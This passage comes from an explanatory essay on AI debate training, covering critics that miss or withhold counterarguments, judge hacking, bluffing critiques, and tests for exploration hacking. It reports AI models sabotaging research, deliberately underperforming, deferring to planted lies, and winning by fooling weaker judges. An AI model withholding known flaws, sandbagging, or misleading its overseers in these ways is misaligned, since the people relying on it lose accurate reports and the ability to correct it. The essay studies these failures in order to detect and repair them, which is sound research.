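This contrast resembles the gap between recognising and stating, but in the 2022 study a person or a program checked whether each critique was valid. Here, the critic could make a valid point and earn no reward because the judge didn't accept it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn much from, or too resistant to changing its judgement.

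A stubborn judge would slow learning considerably. Suppose the judge reaches the right verdict 75% of the time when the critic argues for it and 65% of the time when the critic argues against it. Arguing for the truth then earns only 0.1 more on average than arguing against it in the convincing task, while the right label earns 1 more than the wrong one in the classifying task. According to the formula from Mei and colleagues, the slope towards the truth would be ten times smaller in the convincing task, and random variation in the judge's votes would make it even harder to estimate.

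The critic may also have been unable to explain what was wrong. In mathematics, it can classify a solution by solving the problem itself and comparing the final answers. If the answers differ, it has good reason to think the solution is wrong, but it may not know which step is wrong. Saying only that it got a different answer is unlikely to convince a judge who can't solve the problem.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a related problem in which a model trained to grade proofs could earn full reward by scoring a flawed proof correctly while inventing the flaws it listed. The developers therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed flaws existed and justified the score, and used its assessment when training the grader. A similar check could help explain the slow progress in the convincing task. If the critic quickly learned to name real errors when a checker rewarded it for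 them, the main obstacle would be the judge. If it still learned slowly, the critic probably could not locate the errors.

The convincing task also differs from debate because the critic has to support correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues think convincing a judge of the truth is considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. They did not study these critics' arguments in detail, and they warn that the rewards in the two tasks are not directly comparable.

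### Which failures these tests can detect

None of these tests can identify all five reasons why a decisive counterargument might be missing or fail:

| Reason | Comparing recognition with critiques | Telling debaters to mislead | Training the critic with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic has not found it | Likely if the model also fails to recognise that the answer is wrong | Cannot separate this from obedience | Likely if the critic cannot learn to classify solutions |
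| The critic withholds it | A gap fits this, but also has innocent explanations | Can detect obedience to a prompt, if researchers also read the private reasoning | Cannot detect it |
| No debater can find it | A gap that remains after many critiques fits this | Cannot detect it | Good classifying with poor convincing fits this |
| The judge does not believe it | Cannot detect it, because a person or program checks the critique | Shows only that the judge believes false objections | Good classifying with poor convincing fits this too |
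| The rules leave no room for it | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it |

Deliberate withholding is the hardest of these to test, because researchers first need a model that does it. Kenton and colleagues call their instruction a relatively mild stress test. Training can overcome it just by teaching the model to ignore part of its prompt. A motive acquired in earlier training would be in the model's weights instead, and the model might act on it only for certain subjects. Prompted debaters also gave themselves away in ways that a model practised at concealment might avoid. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that training was slow to correct a planted reluctance to criticise, and slower with weaker judges.

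Testing is also easier in mathematics than in the areas where debate is most needed. With an answer key, researchers know which solutions are wrong, and so when the critic should have objected. Without one, they could insert errors themselves, but a critic that catches inserted errors may still miss natural ones. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, the models often recovered from errors that the researchers had inserted, but when their own reasoning went wrong, they reached the right final answer at most 1.9% of the time. An inserted error often replaces something the model would have got right, whereas a natural error may reflect something it doesn't know, and in self-play the critic probably doesn't know it either.

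Saunders and colleagues suggest another approach for subjects without an answer key. Experts, or people with more time, would decide which answers are wrong, and less knowledgeable people would judge the same answers with the critic's help. Researchers could then check whether the critic's help leads the less knowledgeable judges to the experts' verdicts. This would work only for questions the experts can answer, and it would miss any flaw that the critic knows about but the experts don't.

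## Experiments that sample or search for better counterarguments

Researchers can also look for missing counterarguments without training the critic. They collect many replies to the same answer and keep the ones that work best on the judge. If these replies often change which answer wins, the critic's ordinary replies are missing something that training might teach it.

### Tree search in the 2018 image game

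The oldest experiment of this kind is the handwritten-digit game in the original debate proposal. Two debaters see a digit, and one claims the correct label while the other claims a wrong one. They take turns revealing single pixels to a judge that sees nothing else. After six pixels, the judge picks whichever of the two labels looks more likely. Irving and colleagues used a small image classifier as the judge, which they had trained beforehand on random sets of pixels. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time.

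A program chose each pixel for the debaters, without any learning, by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programs also use. Before every move, it simulated the rest of the game 10,000 times, checked how the judge would rule at the end, and ran more of the simulations on moves that had turned out well. It also played a separate game for each of the nine wrong labels, and the dishonest debater won the image if it won any of those games. The honest debater still won on 88.9% of images. With only four pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

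The liar had to state its label before the first pixel was revealed. When it could instead switch lies depending on how the game went, accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%. Committing to one lie leaves the honest side with fewer arguments to answer.

These results suggest that the game favours honesty when both sides play well, but they don't show that training would produce debaters who play well. The search could query the judge thousands of times about the image being debated, whereas a trained debater must rely on what it learned from other images. Irving and colleagues described their players as the limit of debaters with "no generalization error". The search also started by treating every available pixel as equally promising, so a decisive pixel never started with odds as low as the one in a million that a language model might give a decisive objection.

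Even a thorough search can't find a reply that the rules exclude. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, not the black background. Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. An honest debater could have refuted the claim of an 8 if the rules had let it reveal black pixels where an 8 would be white.

### How much the opponent contributed

Irving and colleagues compared debate with random pixels, so their result doesn't show how much of the gain came from having an opponent. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a 2026 rerun, adds a comparison with consultancy, in which a single adviser names a label and reveals the most convincing evidence for it. The judge sees four of the image's 36 cells. The researchers also varied how hard the players optimised, from picking cells at random to picking the best ones available.

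When the judge stayed fixed, the adviser named the correct label less often as it optimised harder, because it was finding cells that misled the judge. Its accuracy fell on all six sets of images, by between 3.1% and 22.8%. Debate's accuracy stayed about the same. With both methods at full strength, debate was more accurate by 4.8% to 22.9%.

But debate never beat a much simpler method, essentially averaging the judge's opinion over random sets of cells, by more than 2.9%. The researchers concluded that the opponent mostly limited judge hacking. When they trained the judge on the kind of evidence it would see, debate was only about as effective as consultancy. Small images are very different from written arguments, but a study with language models found something similar.

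### Choosing the best of many critiques

Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 answers to each question, 50 critiques of each answer and, for longer debates, 20 rebuttals of each critique. For each question, this took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, then judged whether the answer in each exchange was correct, replying "yes" or "no". The score was the probability it gave to "yes" relative to "no".

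The researchers used best-of-*n* selection to imitate training. A best-of-*n* critic draws *n* critiques at random from the pool, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one that gives the proposer the lowest score. The researchers calculated each answer's expected score against such a critic, used those scores to select among the answers in the same way, and then checked how often the selected answer was correct. Since every exchange already had a score, they could optimise one side more than the other without generating anything new.

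Suppose the pool contains *N* critiques, ranked from the least damaging (1) to the most damaging (*N*). The chance that best-of-*n* selects the critique with rank *r* is

(*r*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above *r*. The second, the chance that every draw ranks below *r*, is subtracted because *r* is never drawn in those cases. For the most damaging critique in a pool of 50, the formula becomes 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>.

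| Critiques drawn | Chance of using the most damaging one | Chance of using one of the five most damaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 41% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 65% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 88% |

In the worked example from the theory section, honesty becomes the better strategy once the critic uses the decisive counterargument in more than 1/6 of debates. If one critique in 50 contains it and the judge finds that critique the most damaging, sampling nine critiques gives a 16.6% chance of including it, just below the threshold, and sampling ten is enough.

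Sampling helps much less when the model hardly ever produces the counterargument. Drawing *n* critiques makes it at most *n* times as likely to appear, so a pool of 50 will probably not contain it. If the critic has a one-in-a-million chance of making the point on each attempt, it would need about 182,000 attempts per debate to have a 1/6 chance of making it at least once.

### Why better critiques added so little

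The experiment covered 28 questions: programming problems, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. The researchers picked questions that Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong but sometimes got right.

On the programming problems, when answers were selected by the judge's score without a critic, the judge approved more answers but fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic reversed this, and it also reduced judge hacking on the Lean proofs. On the grid puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic.

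However, selecting the best of ten critiques made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy on any of the three tasks. Adding rebuttals raised accuracy on programming problems and puzzles, but selecting the best rebuttals did not clearly help either.

Longer debates helped on the other two tasks but not on Lean, where adding a rebuttal made the judge accept more proofs while the proposer's accuracy fell. Letting the proposer think for longer also helped more than debate on Lean, whereas debate helped more than an equal amount of extra thinking on the other two tasks. Arcadia Alignment suggests that Lean proofs mainly require long chains of thought. The judge also had no proof checker, so it may have been easy to persuade that a faulty step was valid.

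With so few questions, the experiment cannot rule out a modest benefit from better critiques. The estimates also get noisier as selection narrows to a few critiques. A check on 30 randomly selected questions gave broadly similar results. The researchers suggest that their questions may have been too easy, or that they did not optimise the proposer hard enough for it to start exploiting an ordinary critic.

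The researchers also turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, so the judge saw all of the critic's reasoning. The critic often raised and withdrew several objections before finding a real one, and by then the judge was suspicious. A critic that could reason in private might therefore have benefited more from selection.

Another possible explanation is that the "unoptimised" critic was an average over all 50 critiques of an answer, so any decisive critique in the pool had already lowered that answer's score a little. In a follow-up comment on the post, one of the researchers reports that averaging over more critiques had a large effect, while picking the harshest ones had very little effect, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

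The worked example shows why this can happen. Taking the best of ten critiques changes which answer wins only when more than about 1.8% but less than 1/6 of the critiques make the decisive point. Above that range, the average alone puts the true answer ahead, and below it, even the best of ten does not.

The sampling result need not conflict with the preliminary training runs in which Kenton and colleagues got no benefit from a fixed critic. Over a long training run, a proposer can learn what the critic tends to miss, but choosing the best of 20 answers gives it little chance to learn this. Sampling also starts over on each question, so it can't show whether a critic would learn a trick that works on all of them.

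### A winning critique with the wrong arithmetic

The most damaging critique is the one that most lowers the judge's score, whether or not it is true. One of Arcadia Alignment's published transcripts shows how much a critique's effect on the score can differ from its accuracy. The problem describes a star-shaped network with *N* arms of *M* points each. A walker starts at the centre and moves at random, and the program has to calculate the average number of steps needed to visit every point. The proposer had guessed a formula, *N* × *M* × (*N* × *M* + *N* − 1), that fitted the one example it checked.

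The formula is wrong, as the case of two arms with one point each shows. It gives six steps, but the walker takes one step to reach the end of an arm, one to return, and on average three more to reach the other end, for a total of five.

Two critiques used this case, and both contained arithmetic errors. In one, the answer was six and the conclusion was that the formula happened to work here, which left the proposer with a score of 0.59. In the other, the answer was four, and the proposer's score fell to zero after the claim that this single counterexample "definitively breaks the formula".

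Arcadia Alignment presents this as a case where selecting better critiques helped. The wrong program did lose, but the judge accepted a false calculation. If a critic made a similar mistake about a correct program, the judge might well accept it, and selection would favour that critique too.

Selection clearly helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the stronger critiques were better at working out numerical counterexamples. It hurt on another problem, where the program searched for the lowest cost using a method that works only if the cost falls and then rises. The critique correctly objected that rounding can produce several dips, but the program still got the right answer on the example it gave, as the critique acknowledged.

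False objections can cancel the benefit of selection. The table below uses the worked example again, with 50 critiques of each answer. One critique of the false answer is decisive and cuts its chance of winning from 70% to 10%. The true answer normally wins 60% of the time, but in the last row one critique of it is a bluff that also cuts its chance to 10%.

| Answer | Average over all 50 critiques | Best of ten critiques |
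|---|---|---|
| False, with one decisive critique | 68.8% | 59.0% |
| True, with no effective bluff | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| True, with one effective bluff | 59.0% | 50.9% |

Without a bluff, selection puts the true answer narrowly ahead. A single effective bluff puts the false answer ahead again by eight percentage points, even though the critic uses the decisive counterargument often enough to pass the 1/6 threshold.

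Searching over styles of argument carries a similar risk. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, left a model's weights fixed and evolved the prompts that told it how to debate. They started with 35 prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority and emotional appeal. The debates were about stories the judge could not read. After each tournament, a program usually discarded the half of each family that had won least, then had a model write variations on the rest.

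In one run, prompts that won more debates also produced more accurate judges, with a correlation of 0.892. That figure may overstate the link, because it covers every family, including one in which the program kept the worst prompts by design. In another run, which lasted 20 generations, prompts based on rational argument led for most of the search, but prompts based on deception overtook them in the last two generations. The link between winning and informing the judge can therefore hold for a while and then fail as the search continues.

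### When a critic improves the judge

Elasky and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether a critic helps a weaker judge decide if an answer is right. They did not select the best critiques, and their critic could agree with the proposer. They mainly compared this setup with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added competition mathematics. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

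| Task | Debater and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
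| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In the original experiments on code and puzzles, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on three of the five pairings. The other two showed no measurable gain, although the data could not rule out a gain smaller than about 3 to 5 points. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. When the researchers removed some instructions telling the judge to be sceptical, the judge's performance without a critic improved, which halved the gain for the larger Qwen pairing on code to 7.3 points.

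The two pairings that did not benefit from debate had a critic no better than the judge and a judge that often summarised objections instead of checking them. In a review of transcripts with correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Where debate helped, the judges worked through the problem themselves at least 78% of the time in every format, and the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

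These two differences always occurred together, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule.

In mathematics, debate beat consultancy for two of the three pairings, but consultancy was a poor baseline. All three judges did worse after the proposer defended its answer than when they saw the answer alone. For gpt-oss, debate scored 0.746 and the answer alone scored 0.750, so the critic seems only to have offset the harm from the proposer's defense. Only the larger Qwen pairing did better with a critique than with the answer alone.

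It is also unclear how much the judges used the content of the objections. The larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead a critic are probably harder, which would explain some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges often accepted the critic's opinion without scrutiny. The verification rates don't settle this, because they come only from correct verdicts. Showing the judge only whether the critic agrees, and then adding the critic's reasons, would test how much those reasons matter.

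A commenter objected that a judge might score higher on macro-F1 merely by rejecting more answers. The researchers recalculated the results using balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers. Debate still beat consultancy by 5.8 to 14.3 points on the five pairings where it had helped. The commenter also pointed out that a critic free to agree is more like an assistant to the judge than an opponent. The researchers accepted this, so their results provide little evidence about a critic rewarded for attacking every answer.

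### When one more counterargument changes the verdict

An additional counterargument is most likely to change a verdict when the judge could not have reached the right verdict alone. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pairing with a model as strong as the debaters, the advantage of debate over consultancy on code shrank from 14 points to 3.3. The stronger judge scored about the same as the weaker one after a debate but higher without a critic, so it must already have been catching many of the errors that the critic had pointed out to the weaker judge. People seem to be similar, since Carro and colleagues found that participants who were less confident at the start gained more from reading a debate.

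The counterargument also has to add to what the judge has already heard. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, where debate helped, full debates and single critiques led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Once the critic had given its opinion and reasons, the rebuttals added nothing measurable. A second consultant who defended a separate answer did not make up for the lack of a critic.

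Rebuttals did help in some of Arcadia Alignment's experiments, and in the training runs by Kenton and colleagues that used a weakened judge. The difference may come from how the critics were instructed or rewarded. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede, and Kenton and colleagues rewarded theirs for winning, so both critics often attacked correct answers and gave the proposer false objections to refute. The critic in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues could agree with the proposer. If so, a further reply helps when the previous one was wrong and the judge has not noticed.

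## Methods for drawing out avoided counterarguments

Sampling can turn up replies that a critic rarely makes, but it can't show that no important ones remain. A developer who wants to rely on a debate-trained model needs evidence that none remain, and the safety case by Buhl and colleagues depends on it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting.

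### The safety argument

The setting is an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for AI research. One copy of the model advises staff and cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours (in place of one or two weeks of human labour), take back something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. The danger is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking results. Buhl and colleagues argue that debate training could prevent this, and their argument has four main claims:

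1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. During use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit ε, because debate training continues.
4. A model with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The fourth claim depends on the assumption that effective sabotage takes many bad actions. If the model takes 200 actions in a run and 1% of them are bad, it averages two bad actions per run, so sabotage that needs ten should be rare if the bad actions are spread roughly evenly across runs. But over 100 runs, 1% is 200 bad actions, and a model intent on sabotage could take them all in one run. Buhl and colleagues rely on resetting the data centre to keep the runs separate, but they concede that copies of one model might coordinate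 without communicating.

A missing counterargument undermines the first claim, and the second and third claims depend on the first. The limit in the second claim applies only at equilibrium, and the third claim relies on continued debates to catch new errors. As a further check, the finished paper goes through several debates, and developers use it only if it survives them all. If each debate had an independent 30% chance of missing a flaw, five debates would all miss it about 0.2% of the time. But if the critic never raises that kind of flaw, all five will miss it.

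### From settled training to a global equilibrium

To support the first claim, a developer has to show that a good pair of debaters exists, that training has settled, and that it has settled at an approximate global equilibrium instead of a local one. A proof could show that good debaters exist and need only a realistic amount of computation. Diminishing returns from further training would show only that it has settled.

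The last step is harder to support. Buhl and colleagues point out that debate is not one of the simple games that computers can solve efficiently, in which one player moves first and all the strategies fit in a table. They also worry that a model may know things only from having seen many examples, and might need an enormous tree of arguments to turn that knowledge into explicit reasons. They assume the model is not capable enough to control how training changes its weights.

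The debaters may still leave rewarding strategies untried. An exploration guarantee is evidence that they are "not foregoing high reward from unexplored strategies". No sound method could give the critic in the worked example such a guarantee. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a reliable method "a major gap", and they do not think anyone could make a strong safety argument of this kind with current techniques.

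They do list some early ideas, which differ a great deal in how far researchers have tested them:

| Method | What it would measure | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the returns to exploration | How much reward further exploration would bring | Proposal |
| Sample many replies from a trusted model | A level of reward that the trained critic should at least match | Tried as a substitute for training, not as a safety test |
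| Explain the trained model mathematically | Whether training stopped at an equilibrium or for lack of exploration | Proposal |
| Analyse the sensitivity of the weights | Whether a little extra data would change the reward a lot | Proposal, though researchers have tried a cruder test with random noise |
| Build deliberately flawed models | Whether a countermeasure works on a known case | Tried, mostly outside debate |
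| Search for revealing contexts | Whether the model makes the argument under a different prompt | A benchmark for search methods |
| Train the critic further against a fixed proposer | How much more the critic could win | A small test on a deliberately flawed critic |

### Forecasts and samples

A developer could train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring on each topic. This model would have to learn from past cases where someone explored further and recorded the result. If no run has ever produced a certain kind of objection, the records contain no reward for it, so the model may predict the same reward for a topic with a well-hidden flaw as for a topic with none. The developer could check the predictions by exploring heavily on a random sample of the topics that seem exhausted, but this would still miss any objection that heavy exploration doesn't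 find.

Another option is to compare the critic with a trusted model, which the developer has good reason to think is not scheming. The trusted model will often be weaker, so it gets many attempts. Suppose it makes the decisive counterargument from the worked example once in 100 attempts. In 50 attempts, it has about a 40% chance of making it at least once. If the judge's scores then identify that attempt, the trusted model beats the false answer about 54% of the time. A trained critic that wins only 30% of the time must be falling at least 24 percentage points short of the win rate it could achieve.

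Comparison with the trusted model sets only a minimum standard. A trained critic that matches the trusted model may still be withholding an objection that the trusted model would never produce, and a more capable critic has more such objections to withhold. Buhl and colleagues also propose using extra samples to estimate what extra training should achieve, but the relation between the two may vary by task. Arcadia Alignment found that selecting better critiques added little, which could mean that the critic was missing little or that its samples didn't include what it was missing.

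### Looking inside the model

Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that exploration guarantees will require new techniques that use the model's internals. They suggest, for example, a "formal heuristic explanation", a mathematical account of why a network behaves as it does that is less strict than a proof. In principle, a developer could use such an account to find out whether the critic's win rate levelled off because no better strategy exists or because training never tried one. But the account would have to cover replies the critic has never given, and the developer would have no data on those to check it against.

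Another suggestion is to study how sensitive the weights are. For some simple models, the error forms a single bowl, so once the weights stop changing, training must have reached the bottom. This is not guaranteed for neural networks. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory that applies to neural networks, may provide ways to measure how a trained network responds to small changes. Buhl and colleagues hope to use it to identify training data that would have an unusually large effect on reward.

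In the worked example, reinforcement learning gets almost no gradient towards the decisive counterargument because the critic hardly ever uses it. Yet a few training examples containing it could greatly raise the critic's win rate. It is hard to know which examples to test. Anyone who could write the right one would already have the counterargument, so the method would have to use the structure of the weights to infer what is missing. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on this research programme, Pfau (2025) said that researchers were "pretty far from such results".

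In a cruder approach, Jang and colleagues trained models to write faulty code when a certain cue appeared, then added random noise to the weights adjusted in that training. Without the cue, more noise made the code steadily worse. With the cue, a moderate amount of noise made the code better, apparently because the noise disrupted the habit of writing faulty code before it destroyed the ability to program. By the same logic, if a critic names more real flaws after a little noise is added to its weights, it may have been withholding them. However, Redwood Research reports that disturbing a model's internals didn't help in its earlier experiments, and it leaves open whether the technique could work on a model with more robust habits.

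### Models with known flaws

In these experiments, researchers build a flawed model on purpose and test whether a countermeasure can find or remove the flaw. If some countermeasures worked reliably, a developer who had used them on a real debater could argue that it is unlikely to have a hidden flaw of the same kind.

Jang and colleagues found that a second model, reading only the final outputs, could distinguish their saboteurs from weaker models that were doing their best. Training on examples of good code also restored the saboteurs' performance within about 100 updates, even in a model that had resisted reinforcement learning. The researchers call these results encouraging but expected, because their models reasoned openly about underperforming and had acquired the flaw through narrow training. More capable models may be less open, and a model that hides its flaw better could pass tests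 that caught these models.

### Contexts in which the critic speaks up

A critic that withholds an argument under one prompt may give it under another. In *Eliciting bad contexts* (2025), Irving, Bloom and Korbak describe the general problem of a model that behaves innocuously in one context but in some sense "knows" of a related context in which it would have inserted a backdoor or ignored a security bug. They want a method for finding the second context from the first.

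In debate, the search could run in the opposite direction, from a context where the critic withholds an objection to one where it raises it. In the earlier code-review example, Bob never mentions that the live system runs a different version of the library. If a search found that he does mention it when the prompt describes the program as a student exercise, the developer would have the objection and would know that Bob was capable of making it. Redwood Research suggests doing a simple version of this by hand, by changing a detail that should hardly matter, such as whether a research task is about making AI safer or more capable, and checking whether performance changes a lot.

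Automating the search is much harder. Irving, Bloom and Korbak doubt that a general method would scale easily to very strong models, even though it only has to find a string of text. They call using a model's internals to guide the search "a powerful and underexplored area". *ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark for such searches, scores an altered text on how strongly it brings out the target behaviour and how fluent it is. Current methods struggle to do well on both.

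The prompt's fluency matters because a search that can use any string of characters may make a model produce almost anything, and the output is then little evidence of what the model knew. This is less of a problem in debate, because people can judge an objection on its merits even if a strange prompt produced it. A bigger problem is that nobody can describe an unseen counterargument in advance. The search would have to look for whatever lowers the proposer's score, so it would also find bluffs.

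### Training new critics against a fixed proposer

Buhl and colleagues also suggest training the critic further while keeping the proposer's policy fixed. If the proposer's reward doesn't fall significantly, they would take this as evidence against exploration hacking. A developer could carry out the test as follows:

1. Save both debaters at the end of training and stop updating the proposer.
2. Measure the proposer's win rate against the current critic.
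3. Train several new critics against the saved proposer, with different starting points and more exploration than before.
4. Choose the best new critic and measure the proposer's win rate against it on fresh questions.

The result is a gap:

gap = (proposer's win rate against the current critic) − (its win rate against the best critic found)

In the worked example, the false answer wins 70% of the time against ordinary criticism and 10% against the decisive counterargument. If the proposer always gives the false answer and a new critic learns to use the counterargument every time, the gap is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

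Because the game is zero-sum, the gap is also how much the current critic could gain by changing its policy. The gap would be zero at a global equilibrium. A full test of equilibrium would also train new proposers against a fixed critic, since neither side should be able to improve at equilibrium. If one model plays both roles, the developer has to make a separate copy for each, or training the critic would change the proposer too. Kenton and colleagues note that separate weights double the memory needed.

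The fresh questions in step 4 help the developer avoid mistaking luck for skill. If 20 new critics were all exactly as good as the current one and the developer tested each in 100 debates, the critic with the highest score would appear to win eight or nine percentage points more often than it really does.

An average can also hide a serious problem. If the proposer gives the false answer to only 5% of questions, and the critics do equally well on the rest, the overall gap is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. The developer would need about 2,100 independent debates against each critic for a gap that small to reach two standard errors, and might dismiss it even then. It is better to measure the gap separately for each topic and look for the questions where it is largest.

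If the proposer has learned to be honest, the new critics have nothing to expose, so the gap could be zero even if the current critic can no longer refute the false answer. To test for this, the developer needs a fixed proposer that lies.

### A trial with a fixed liar

Brown and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind, in which a fixed proposer answered multiple-choice questions and lied on half of them. The critic, a small Llama model, had to agree or disagree with each answer. The researchers kept only questions that the critic could answer correctly when asked directly. They then fine-tuned the critic to defer to the proposer on health questions. The fine-tuned critic caught 8% of the lies on that subject, compared with 56% for the original model.

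Next, they trained the critic with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts. Even with a judge that never rewarded deferring to a lie, the critic recovered slowly. After 6,380 updates, it caught about 74% of health lies and was still improving. A critic without the planted habit had levelled off near 90% much earlier.

If every uncaught lie counts as a win for the proposer, the new critic revealed a gap of about 66 percentage points, when it could have revealed at least 82. A developer who had stopped sooner would have found a smaller gap. The critic caught some lies from the start, so unless those all came from a few questions, never trying the right behaviour doesn't fully explain its difficulty.

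Weaker judges slowed recovery further. Two AI judges did slightly worse than simulated judges that caught lies at the same rate. Brown and colleagues suggest this may be because an AI judge makes the same mistakes repeatedly, so the critic has a stable set of questions on which it can defer without penalty. They did not test this explanation. A critic in a real debate would also have a harder task, because it would have to explain what was wrong with the answer.

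### Interpreting the gap

If the new critic's wins are legitimate, a large gap shows that the current critic is missing replies that work, but not why. In the experiment with the fixed liar, the critic deferred because of its fine-tuning, and nobody had trained it to reason about avoiding detection. A critic with a secret plan, a critic that had come to rely on a stock objection, or the ordinary training flaws that Brown and colleagues describe, such as a noisy judge, could produce the same gap.

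If a few examples or a change of prompt immediately get the new critic to give the reply, the old critic was probably capable of giving it too, though this doesn't prove that it was withholding the reply on purpose. If the reply appears only after long training or with a more capable model, the old critic may never have found it.

The new critic may also have won by fooling the judge. In the runs by Kenton and colleagues without word limits, the critic soon won almost every debate. A fixed-proposer test with the same rules could show a gap nearly as large as the proposer's original win rate, even if the old critic had missed nothing. When the developer knows which answers are true, measuring the gap separately for true and false answers helps. With the numbers from the worked example:

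| What the best new critic has learned | Gap on false answers | Gap on true answers |
|---|---|---|
| The decisive counterargument | 0.6 | 0 |
| A bluff that cuts any answer's chance of winning to 10% | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A bluff looks identical to a real counterargument when the developer tests only false answers. If the correct answers aren't known, the developer could ask experts to read some of the debates in which the verdict changed. The developer could also repeat the judging with a different model, since a trick that the critic learned from the first model may not work on the second.

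A small gap is weak evidence that nothing is missing, because the best critic found may be far from the best one possible. A new critic that starts from the old critic's weights starts out avoiding the same counterarguments. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of using the decisive counterargument in each debate, it has only a 3% chance of trying it in 30,000 debates. In the other 97% of tests, the developer would probably measure a gap near zero when the true gap was 0.6. Ten independent tests of this length would raise the chance of seeing the counterargument to only 26%.

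Starting some critics from a different model may help more than repeating the test. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic may miss the same errors as a judge from the same model family, and that a critic from another family might raise different kinds of objections. But different models can still omit the same counterarguments if they learned from similar data.

The gap can also be small while the false answer keeps winning, either because the judge doesn't accept a valid objection or because the argument is obfuscated.

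A developer could estimate how informative a small gap is by planting omissions. For example, the developer could train ten copies of the critic, each to avoid a different known objection, and run the test on each copy. A small gap on the real critic would mean little if the new critics recovered only three of the ten objections. It would mean more if they recovered all ten, although planted omissions may be easier to undo than natural ones.

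### Repairing the training

Once someone has found a missing counterargument, the developer can use it to correct the training. The full procedure remains a proposal, though researchers have tested some of its parts:

1. Check that the counterargument is true.
2. Add it to the critic's training data.
3. Ask the judge to evaluate the proposer's answer again with the counterargument in the transcript, and use the new verdict as the reward.
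4. Continue training both debaters.
5. Test again for missing replies.

Adding the counterargument to the training data solves the problem of waiting for the critic to try it. In the worked example, the slope from reinforcement learning is 0.6*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that the critic uses the counterargument. If the critic instead learns by imitating an example, the slope of the usual training objective is

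1 − *q*

When *q* is one in a million, this is about 1.7 million times as steep. In the simplified model with two options, reinforcement learning with exact slopes needs about 2.1 million updates to raise *q* to the 1/6 threshold, while imitation with the same step size needs 16.

A real critic would also have to learn when the objection applies. If it raised the objection in every debate, it would be bluffing whenever the objection was false. The training data should therefore include different wordings of the objection, different answers with the same flaw, and correct answers to which the objection doesn't apply.

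When the judge evaluates the false answer again, its chance of winning should fall from 70% to 10%, so training will discourage it. Other answers with the same flaw may also have received too much reward, so the developer should look for them and have the judge re-evaluate them. If the verdict doesn't change, teaching the critic to repeat the point won't help, and the developer has to improve the judge or give the critic more room to explain. AI judges may not benefit from the extra argument. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate clearly improved people's judgements but had mixed effects on those of weaker AI models.

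Both debaters need to keep learning. If the critic stayed fixed, the proposer could look for other flaws that the critic misses. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics were no better than having no critic. But if the proposer becomes honest, the critic may stop practising the counterargument and forget it. The developer can prevent this by continuing to show the critic some false answers, perhaps from an older proposer. If at least a tenth of the critic's debates involve these false answers, the slope for the counterargument stays at least a tenth of what it would be if every answer were false.

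### How far one repair spreads

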